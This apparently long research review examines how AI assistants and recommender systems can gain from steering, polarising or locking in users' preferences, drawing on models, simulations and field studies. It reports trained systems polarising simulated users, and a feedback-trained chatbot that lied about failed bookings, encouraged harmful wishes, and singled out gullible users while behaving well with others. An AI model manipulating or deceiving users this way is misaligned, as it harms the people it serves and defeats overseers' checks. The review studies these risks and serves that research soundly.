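Suppose she starts at θ = 0, so she enjoys only plates and gets 1 point per soup from them. A person who enjoyed only onions would get 3 points per soup, because three onions go into every pot. The robot therefore has an incentive to make her prefer onions. It can do this without persuading her, by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and, because she cares about the score, starts carrying onions.

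If the robot then carries the plates itself, her three onions for the first soup are worth 0, 0.5 and 0.75 to her as her taste shifts, for a total of 1.25 points, already more than the 1 point she would have had from a plate. She gets about 2.8 points for the second soup, and over ten soups she gets 28 points from onions instead of 10 from plates. The robot knows her preferences throughout, so it gains only because onions give her more chances to enjoy herself.

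The example leaves out how long the soups take. If blocking the plates meant the pair made even one fewer soup, they would lose 25 points plus her enjoyment of that soup, and blocking would be worthwhile only in a game long enough for more than 15 soups. So a strong shared goal can outweigh such an incentive in a short game but not in a long one. The example is a thought experiment, and how fast her tastes change is an assumption.

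### How far ahead the assistant counts

Before Carroll and colleagues' work, researchers disagreed about whether a longer planning horizon strengthens or weakens a system's incentive to influence people. Some, including Krueger and colleagues, recommended keeping systems short-sighted so that they have no reason to change people. Others gave examples in which an agent that looks only one step ahead still has an incentive to influence people, or in which a longer horizon removes that incentive. Carroll and colleagues argue that all of them were right about some kinds of influence, because the horizon affects the incentive in several ways at once.

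A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes N steps to change someone's mind, an agent whose training episodes are shorter than N steps cannot do it during training, so it never learns that doing so increases its reward. A longer horizon also gives the assistant more time to make up for the reward it gives up by influencing the person. The AI can convert Bob in a single step at any horizon, but it gains by doing so only if it counts reward over at least three steps.

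However, a longer horizon also makes the score include later harms. In the clickbait example, a site can show a reader honest news or a misleading headline. The headline gets more clicks now, but she becomes disillusioned and gets less out of every later visit. Suppose news is worth 5 a visit while she trusts the site, the headline is worth 8, and every visit after she has been fooled is worth 1. A site that counts only the present visit shows the headline, since 8 is more than 5. If it counts two visits, showing the headline first gives 8 + 1 = 9, and showing news first gives at least 5 + 5 = 10.

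The site does even better, with a total of 13, if it shows news on the first visit and the headline on the second. A system with a fixed final step therefore still has an incentive to fool her at the end, like the assistant that blocks a new restaurant on the thirtieth evening of a month. A site that replans at each visit and always looks at least two visits ahead never reaches a last visit, so it keeps showing news.

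*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) studies a related trade-off, in which dissatisfied users may leave and the content with the highest immediate reward is not always what keeps them. If reward and satisfaction are linearly related, and users' engagement patterns are not too complex, a system can compute the best long-run policy efficiently. That policy protects users only from influence that drives them away, so it doesn't protect a user like Bob, who is more engaged after the change than before.

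According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested optimizing over longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons could also let a recommender system find slower strategies, such as encouraging addiction, that a short-sighted system would never find. They leave open whether recommender systems in use find such harmful strategies.

The horizons at which influence is best need not all lie on one side of a threshold either. In one of their constructed cases, an AI gets a reward of 1 per step for leaving a person alone. Influencing her takes two steps at −10 each, after which she gives it 9, then 8, then 7, falling by 1 each step and eventually going below zero. Over five steps, influence yields a total of 4 and inaction 5. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to a horizon of fifteen. At sixteen, inaction leads by 16 to 15, and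 it remains better at every longer horizon. They also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one, although they doubt that anything like it would come up in practice.

### Short-sighted systems that steer anyway

An assistant that counts only the reward from the present step has no reason to influence what a person will want later, but its actions may still change or preserve those wants. With ordinary Bob it does nothing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him more theories is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100, so it shows him more, which prevents him from reverting. The site that counts only the present visit fools its reader, and she stops trusting it as a side effect. Because the site gains nothing from her loss of trust, it has no instrumental control incentive over her trust, in the terms of Farquhar and colleagues.

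People can also easily misjudge whether a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The system chooses one video at a time, without planning. But the watch time in its training data depends on what it recommended later in each session, so its predictions already include the effects of its own future behaviour.

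When developers retrain the system on the new data and redeploy it, they repeat the two steps of a standard reinforcement learning method: estimating how well the current policy performs, then choosing the best action under that estimate. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system converges to the policy that maximises watch time over the whole session. Its effective horizon is then the period covered by the longest-term metric it predicts. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate estimates are hard to get, that users change for other reasons, and that real systems also filter and reorder what they show.

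Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted learners stay short-sighted. They call an incentive *hidden* if it is present but the learner behaves as if it were not, and they built very simple tasks to find out which training methods leave it hidden. In one task, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have an average of zero, so the intended answer is to predict zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be zero at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but it removes all the uncertainty about the first. It therefore lowers the total error in the long run whenever the variance of the first number is above about 0.25.

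A program trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted zero, as intended. The researchers then kept the same measure of performance but added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Some of these programs learned to make a prediction that raised their error at the present step but made the next step easier. Gradient descent corrects only the error at the present step, but population-based training favoured these copies because they had lower errors when it compared them.

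In another task, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round, so an agent trained to value only the present reward should always defect. Some learning methods produced agents that cooperated anyway. One was Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose users' interests drift in response to what it shows them. Recommender systems with population-based training made those interests drift earlier, faster and further, and changed the user base more than other systems that performed equally well. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence that real readers change this way. It does show that a developer can unintentionally increase the drift by changing the training method, even if the objective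 stays the same.

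## How do these incentives lead to preference lock-in?

These incentives lead to lock-in when an assistant gains by keeping a person's preferences where they are, or when it learns from choices that it has already narrowed. The assistant may have changed her preferences beforehand, as the AI did with Bob and the conspiracy theories, or it may hold her to the preferences she started with. One objective meant to stop assistants from steering people rewards holding them to their original preferences.

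Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where an AI system keeps a person in a particular reward function for as long as she deals with it. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which other writers use for whole societies. Preference lock-in is broader and covers any case where preferences have become hard to revise, whatever the cause. Either kind can occur without the other. Bob's preferences are still easy to revise, because he returns to his ordinary self one step after the AI stops showing him theories. A greedy learner who has settled on the worse restaurant may be stuck for good, even if no assistant gains from keeping her there.

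### Judging everything by the first preferences

The objective in the previous section judges each step by the person's preferences at that step. The alternative judges every step by θ_0, the preferences she has at the start:

U_IR = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

IR stands for "initial reward". Its score ignores later changes of taste, which is meant to leave the assistant no reason to cause them. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers may already use something close to IR when they learn a model of what a person wants and then train a system against that fixed model. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a man called Charlie. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

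If Bob is his ordinary self at the start, the AI does nothing, which seems right. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, ten steps of theories are worth 1,000 by his starting preferences and ten steps of inaction are worth −1,000, so the AI shows him theories throughout. He would have returned to his ordinary self if the AI had left him alone. The AI therefore influences him, by the definition in the previous section, even though his preferences stay the same. If he changes his mind by chance, the best policy by his starting preferences is to change it back.

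People sometimes ask to be held to their earlier preferences. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to help her order fast food, it is unclear whether it should follow her earlier instruction or her new request. Under the initial-preferences objective, the assistant always follows the earlier instruction, even when she has good reasons for the new request.

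### The cook who never tries onions

In the Overcooked kitchen, the robot that scored each moment by the cook's preferences at that moment blocked the plates so that she would come to like carrying onions. A robot that scores every moment by her initial preferences blocks the onions instead.

She starts out caring only about plates and the score. Carroll and colleagues suppose that she wanders into a far corner of the kitchen, finds nothing of interest and heads back. On the way she could drop an onion into a pot with almost no extra effort, which would raise the score. But delivering one onion would move θ from 0 to ½, and she would then prefer a plan in which she works with onions. Her initial preferences give that work no value, so the robot has an incentive to stop her from delivering the onion.

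By her initial preferences, a soup is worth 26 points if she carries the plate and 25 if the robot does. Suppose that letting her use the onion would have gained the pair one extra soup, and that she would then have worked with onions for the rest of the game. Blocking her loses that soup but gains one point on each of the others, so it is worthwhile only if the game is long enough for more than 25 soups. In that case, the robot gives up a soup to keep her from finding out that she likes onions.

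Bob's AI keeps him from changing his mind only as a side effect, since it would score just as well if he did so while it went on showing him theories. The cook's robot, by contrast, has what the previous section called an instrumental control incentive over her tastes, because she acts on them and her actions affect its score. Holding the reward function fixed removes the robot's incentive to influence how she judges each moment, but not its incentive to influence what she does.

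The effects of blocking might also last after the robot is gone. The kitchen example comes from *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which considers an agent whose goal is to get its partner to use tomatoes. The paper suggests that if the agent keeps her from the onions for long enough, she may adapt and pick up only tomatoes from then on.

### Why asking again may not help

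An obvious fix is to ask people again from time to time what they prefer and retrain the system on their new answers. This works for changes that the assistant could not prevent. If the cook spent a summer working in another kitchen and came back fond of onions, retraining would teach the system this new preference.

Asking a person what she prefers does not work as a check if the assistant has prevented her preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person who is locked in may say she prefers to stay as she is. The cook has never delivered an onion, so she says truthfully that she prefers plates. Suppose Bob has a 1% chance of returning to his ordinary self at each step, and the AI makes him want the theories again in the next step. A developer who asks him at a random moment has about a 99% chance of hearing that he wants the theories, and will then retrain the AI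 to keep showing them. If the developer asked while Bob was his ordinary self, the retrained AI would leave him alone and he would stay that way.

More frequent retraining creates more chances for such a moment, but it doesn't help the cook, whose taste never changes while the robot is there.

### The man who wanted to be a poet

The same objective can also push preferences away from where they started. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life, and each further step as a poet is worth −10 to him.

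An assistant that judges everything by the ambitious Derek's preferences gets him to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him forever. In doing so, the assistant changes his reward function, because fulfilling his ambition requires a life that alters what he wants. The assistant gives no weight to his present misery. Carroll and colleagues note that such examples can have an arbitrarily low present reward.

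Some people would say that the assistant was right to help Derek start, since he had accepted the risk of unhappiness. It is harder to defend an assistant that keeps urging him after he has tried the life and wants to stop. In a stranger example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but is more unhappy about his drinking than before.

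### How narrowing confirms itself

A person's preferences can also become locked in through a feedback loop that no one plans. An assistant narrows what it offers, so she tries fewer things and her choices become more uniform. The assistant treats this uniformity as evidence that it predicts her preferences well, and narrows its offers further.

Theoretical models support most of this loop. In the menu example, an assistant gains by removing the other two dishes once it is more than 57.6% confident of the diner's favourite. Chan and colleagues proved that overriding the choices of someone who always picks what has seemed best so far can keep them from ever trying the better option. A diner who never tries anything new makes uniform choices.

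The weakest step in the argument is that uniform choices make the assistant more confident. As in the menu example, an assistant that takes its own menu into account learns nothing from serving her a single dish. But suppose an assistant serves only ramen and treats each dinner as her free choice from all three dishes. It starts out 60% confident that she likes ramen best and considers the other two equally likely. With λ = 1, someone who likes ramen best would pick it 57.6% of the time, and someone who prefers another dish would pick it 21.2% of the time. Each dinner therefore multiplies the odds in favour of ramen by about 2.7. The assistant's confidence rises to 80% after one dinner, 97% after three and 99.6% after five, although it has learned nothing about her preferences.

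This false confidence makes it harder for her to correct the assistant. Before those five dinners, two orders of salad from the full menu would have changed the assistant's best guess, but afterwards it takes seven. The growth in confidence comes from an error in the assistant's model, not from an incentive. An assistant without the error may still narrow the menu and leave her stuck, but doing so does not make it more confident in its guess.

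*LLM Biases* (2026) analyses recommendation systems that developers retrain on choices made partly by AI agents acting for users. In its model, the retrained system amplifies the patterns in those choices and shifts its recommendations towards a narrow part of the catalogue. The long-run diversity of recommendations depends on what share of the data reflects users' own preferences.

It is still a conjecture that the loop changes what people want, as well as what they do and what an assistant believes about them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), on conversations in which people and language models shift each other's opinions, warns that systems which agree too readily could create personal echo chambers and harden existing beliefs. *MemBubble* (2026) is an early benchmark for how a system's memory affects the variety of what it offers, mainly on open-ended tasks. *The social consequences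 of AI delegation* (2026) reports controlled studies in which generative AI improved individuals' work while reducing diversity, but says the full loop, in which more uniform human work becomes the training data for the next system, has not been studied.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to test such a loop across a whole population. They define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade. They hypothesize that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the reinforced beliefs again.

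They began with a mathematical model in which N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a new noisy measurement every round. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, and each person treats the announcement as independent evidence. But it already contains her own earlier estimate, so she counts that estimate twice, and the AI then learns from her inflated confidence. Let τ_AI be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate and τ_P the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true value if

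(N − 1) · τ_AI · τ_P > 1

Above this threshold, the recycled evidence outgrows the new measurements and the group becomes confident of a wrong answer, while below it everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people and one AI, the group passes the threshold if both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking and the AI's knowledge from other sources work against lock-in.

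For one person with her own assistant, lock-in requires the product of the two weights to exceed 1, so at least one of them must give the other's beliefs more weight than its own. The result is therefore much stronger for a shared system than for a personal one. It also concerns a fact with a right answer. A woman who is still finding out what she likes is in a similar position, since each dinner is a noisy measurement of her taste. However, the mathematical model gives her a new measurement every round whatever she believes, and an assistant that narrows her menu would take some of those measurements away.

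The researchers then used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each simulated person held a written opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the people revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. Another model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

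On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg started out divided, averaging about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues found the same convergence across eight runs. But the participants were all copies of one model, had equal authority and received no new evidence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed groups end up less polarised. A simulation without people may therefore overstate how far people would converge.

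Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts in users' messages tended to be. Their main tests covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected to morality, politics or religion.

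Diversity on these value-laden concepts fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a newer model version. The trend in their main measure turned downward at all three switches they could test. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo version, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and one pointed weakly the other way. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were significant. The fall in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

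The results are mixed, and Qiu and colleagues call them early-stage evidence. They do not know why diversity fell at the switches, and other changes over time could explain it. The data also don't show whether the models learned anything from the users. The analysis assumes that these users' conversations resembled those of ChatGPT users in general, which OpenAI may have used to train newer versions.

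Even a well-established fall in diversity would not show that anyone's preferences were locked in. The study measured what people wrote about, which depends on what they use a chatbot for as well as on what they want. A group can also become less diverse while its members become freer to change their preferences, and vice versa. If ten people rotate through the same five restaurants, the group looks uniform, but each of them could easily drop one. If each person instead ate a different dish from the others and never tried anything else, the group would be more diverse, but all ten might be locked in. Testing for lock-in would mean following the same people over time and checking whether they still revise their preferences when they have a good reason to.

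### Updating faster

If an assistant holds people back because its picture of them is out of date, it could update the picture faster. Three Google DeepMind researchers explore this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, each person's values have an optimum, which depends on circumstances and moves over time. At each step, she closes a fraction w of the distance between her values and the optimum. Her assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength p, and closes a fraction k of the gap between that picture and her actual values. If circumstances move steadily at speed v, she ends up trailing them by

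lag = (v / w) · (1 + p / k)

Without an assistant, the lag is v / w. An assistant increases the lag more when the pull (p) is stronger or updating (k) is slower. With the paper's default values (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, p = 0.1 and k = 0.1), the assistant doubles the lag from 0.04 to 0.08. Raising k to 0.5 reduces it to 0.048.

The simulations of 1,000 people with assistants gave similar results. After a sudden shift in circumstances, people took far longer to recover when p was above 0.25 and k below 0.1, and faster updating removed much of the delay. After an extreme shift in one run, people with a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, because in this model people trust an assistant that matches them even when both are out of date. The paper concludes that fast updating may "partially prevent value lock-in", but warns that it could also cause oscillations and be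 hard to implement.

In another simulation, the assistant weakened its pull and updated its picture of the person faster whenever the person was far from the optimum. Weakening the pull alone was not enough, because the assistant's outdated picture dragged people back after they had adapted. But a real assistant could not follow this rule without knowing which values suit the person's circumstances, which is much of what it is trying to learn.

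A further difficulty is that the assistant in this model only ever pulls a person towards her own past. An assistant with an incentive to change her would pull her to one side of it. Suppose it always aims 0.1 away from its current picture of her, in the direction that is easiest to satisfy, while circumstances stay still. Once she stops moving, the assistant's picture matches her, and the pull to one side exactly balances the pull of circumstances. Her values have then shifted by 0.1 · p / w = 0.2, and k has dropped out of the result. It affects only how quickly she gets there:

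| Share of the gap the assistant closes per step (k) | Lag when circumstances move steadily | Final shift when the assistant pulls to one side | Steps until she has shifted by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never updates) | grows without limit | 0.07 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.2 | 16 |

An assistant that updates faster holds her less to outdated preferences, but it also treats each shift it has caused as her new starting point. One that never updates holds her back the most but shifts her preferences the least. When circumstances don't correct a taste, w is zero and the shift never stops, and faster updating speeds it up. These figures come from adding one assumption to the DeepMind model, and they aren't evidence of how strongly real assistants influence people's preferences.

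The problem is the same as with Bob, who sincerely says he wants the theories. To tell whether she made a change herself or the assistant caused it, the assistant needs evidence it has not influenced, such as what she orders when she eats out without its help.

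## Have systems in use been found to reshape wants in this way?

Only part of this has been found in systems in use. Field experiments have found that recommendation algorithms change what people watch and, on one platform, some of their political opinions. None of these experiments was designed to test whether an algorithm gains by changing people, as some assistants in the models do. Researchers have trained systems that gain by changing people, but only with simulated people.

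### Russell's claim and the request for evidence

The best-known claim that systems in use reshape wants comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media platforms typically design their algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items she sees. Russell argues that such an algorithm does better by changing users "so that they become more predictable" than by just showing them things they like, because it can feed predictable users items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

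This claim has two parts, that recommendations change people and that training favours those recommendations because the changed people click more. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asked an online forum for evidence. zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that any system did so yet, because changing people is hard. Noise would probably swamp any gain from making them predictable, as would the gain from showing them what they already like to click. People may also click differently because they have new information, not new wants. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will probably click on its later videos, but she may have wanted that sort of thing all along.

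A commenter called reallyeli thought a simpler explanation fitted the facts as well. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows them more of it, and they become more extreme. This could happen even if the change in users did nothing to improve the algorithm's results. SamClarke replied that it doesn't matter whether an algorithm "intentionally" radicalises anyone if changing users is a good way to score well in training. Leaving intentions aside, reallyeli then proposed asking whether training would still select an algorithm that showed people extreme content if that content did not make their views more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks straight away.

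Others thought Russell was probably right. The commenter nora argued that the pressure towards what he describes is strong if people's wants are malleable and algorithms are good enough to detect this, and that both conditions probably hold. Flodorner pointed out that Facebook had experimented with managing its notifications using reinforcement learning, which can take later rewards into account. It was unclear from Facebook's paper whether a method that considered only immediate rewards would have done as well. Ozzie Gooen thought that news outlets clearly change people's politics, so an algorithm that directs people to outlets must do so too. zdgroff replied that changing someone's politics takes long exposure, and that the clicks collected along the way would far outweigh anything the algorithm gained from the change.

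Both accounts predict that an algorithm will show content that changes people if it also gets immediate clicks. They differ when such content gets fewer of them. An algorithm that shows it anyway is giving up immediate clicks to change people. reallyeli suggested offering an algorithm this choice, between an item that people are likely to click and a less attractive one that polarises those who do click.

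### Why a recommender is not an assistance game

An assistance game treats a person's choices as evidence about her reward. In Russell's example, the system is instead scored on the choices themselves, so a click on a headline she regrets reading counts as much as a click on one she enjoys.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use θ for interests that a user's clicks do not fully reveal. For example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics, although their records are identical. Unlike in an assistance game, the recommender's reward is a fixed function of clicks, and θ affects only which clicks come next.

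The safety result for assistance games doesn't apply to a recommender scored on clicks, because the recommender has no uncertainty about its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that several remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward functions don't transfer either. Those remedies assume that a person's hidden preferences don't affect what the system observes next, but a recommender that learns from clicks depends on that effect.

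Both reasons for changing θ also apply to recommenders, which can get more clicks from users who are easier to satisfy or predict. Kasirzadeh and Evans call influence on θ *user tampering* when it raises the recommender's expected reward. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect people's interests. This test is close to reallyeli's and can be run in a simulation.

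### Shown in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Based on studies of real social media users, the researchers assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

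Showing this user only left-wing posts earns 12 clicks on average. If k right-wing posts are enough to bring her to the cap, showing those first and left-wing posts afterwards earns

0.1k + 0.75 · (30 − k)

clicks, which is more than 12 for any k up to 16. The simulated environment therefore rewards polarising her even if it takes half the session.

A recommender trained by Q-learning on five kinds of user learned to polarise left-wing and right-wing users. In the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the kind of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which now got more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, and it showed them posts that matched their initial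 interests. It also used the strategy with kinds of user absent from its training.

In the second quarter the recommender gave up clicks to change people, so reallyeli's simpler explanation doesn't account for that behaviour. But a crude alternative, which picked posts at random for the first ten steps and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per post, earned a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training runs kept arriving at the polarising strategy when a less harmful one earned about as much. The similar totals also suggest that polarising people on purpose earned little extra, even here. The comparison isn't clean, because about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident.

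These users became more eager to click, which makes them easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates the predictability that Russell, a co-author, had written about. Its users' tastes are points on a circle, and an item engages a user more the closer it lies to her taste. Users choose from a list by the noisily rational rule, but λ, which sets how consistently they choose, depends on their taste. It peaks at 1 at one point on the circle and at 4 at another. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from users whose tastes make them choose consistently.

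The researchers also modelled how tastes change, adapting an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences. In this model, users shift towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy, while trying to keep the enjoyment they get from their current ones. They base these expectations on what they see, so a recommender that shows a lot of one thing leads them to want it.

A real platform can't observe any of this, so Carroll and colleagues tested whether it could learn how tastes change from ordinary records. They generated 10,000 sessions of ten choices each and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them. The network estimates a user's next preferences from what she has seen and chosen so far. The researchers assume a rule that turns this estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and they train the network by comparing predicted with actual choices. To forecast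 the effect of a new recommender, they feed the predicted choices back into the network as if they were history, one step at a time. The estimates were nearly as good as those calculated from the true rules.

They then trained short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders and judged the users' choices in three ways: by the preferences users had at the time, by the ones they had started with, and by the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last is the researchers' stand-in for how tastes would change without interference. The penalised recommenders had all three measures in their training objective, with equal weight. These are the totals when the researchers used the true rules for both training and scoring:

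| Recommender | Judged by preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender drove users' tastes into one small region of the circle and got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. Judged by users' original tastes, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

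With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users' tastes much closer to where they would have gone anyway. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30%, which left this recommender with less engagement than the ordinary short-sighted one. The high sum of engagement and the penalty term is not independent evidence of success, because the penalised recommenders were trained on that sum.

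The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on the learned model of users. Under the true rules, its sum was 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one trained the same way. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, so a platform relying on that model would have underestimated the damage. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They warn that real settings may differ and that real people's tastes probably change in more complicated ways.

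A platform's users can also become more predictable without anyone changing their mind, if the ones it predicts badly leave. In the news site that Krueger and colleagues simulated, users come back more often when the top article interests them. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to shape users by rotating recommenders among separate copies of the site, so that no recommender stayed to benefit from its effect on them. The same method worked in their simplest tasks but not on the news site. So if real users' clicks become more uniform, researchers have to check whether some users have left before concluding that the others' preferences have changed.

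These papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. Carroll and colleagues noted at the time that nobody had measured how much preference manipulation happens in practice. Later researchers tried to make the simulated users more realistic. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), some have based models of changing tastes on psychological theories, while others learn the changes from data, as Carroll and colleagues did.

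### Shown in trained language models

Chatbots also collect clicks, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers train on these ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on ratings of its own conversations, which lasted one or two turns. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations, in which users asked for therapy-like support, help with a booking, advice on a risky step, or views on politics.

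At first, all the simulated users were ones who might rate a harmful answer highly. The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training, and its behaviour became more extreme. Much of this behaviour did not involve changing what anyone wanted. In the therapy conversations, users who wanted to take drugs or steal something rated the chatbot highly for supporting them, and it learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with whatever political view a question revealed, and to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

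Two other behaviours look more like steering. Some users were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying a cigarette. Those who took it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. After a booking failed, the chatbot also sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants to go doesn't mind having no ticket, so this is a small case of making a want easy to satisfy. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic.

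In a further experiment on the therapy conversations, only 2% of users gave such ratings. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. It still did this when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding standard safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did not prevent much of the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Those tests had mostly failed to detect the problem before. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead learned to talk users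 out of their trips, which is harder to notice.

These experiments changed the behaviour of real language models but involved no real users. Williams and colleagues defend this design by arguing that the 2% result needs only a small minority of people to give poor feedback. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgments led models to mislead the people judging them. When Williams and colleagues tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, they did not find notably more harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot would learn the slow steering that the theory predicts at long horizons.

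Other researchers have measured sycophancy in models they did not train for the study. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which 11 models took the user's side in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side that was. It also cites an analysis of human ratings in which matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The ratings came from the collection that Williams and colleagues used as safety data, which may be one reason the data helped so little.

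Researchers disagree about how much training on ratings causes sycophancy, since some have found it in models before any such training and others have not. *Locating Sycophancy* attributes part of the disagreement to a common measure, how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. This rate depends on both how strongly the user's claim pushes the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and later training mostly changes the second. All these measurements are of models' answers, so they don't show whether the answers changed the people who read them.

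### Shown in people: what they watch

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field experiment, which followed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start of the experiment, while the other got every improvement as Netflix introduced it. The second group watched more and relied more on recommendations. Their viewing moved from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, while the least popular ones barely gained.

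This is evidence against the simple view that better algorithms push everyone towards the same few things, though all the researchers worked for Netflix. They explain the result with a model in which each person's tastes are fixed and the recommender gets better at guessing them. But the evidence covers only what people played, which can't rule out that some tastes changed too.

Variety across a platform is also a poor guide to any one person. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users, in which personalised podcast recommendations reduced the variety of what each person played but increased the variety across all of them. These are also measures of behaviour, so they don't show whether a listener with a narrower selection lost interest in other podcasts or just stopped coming across them.

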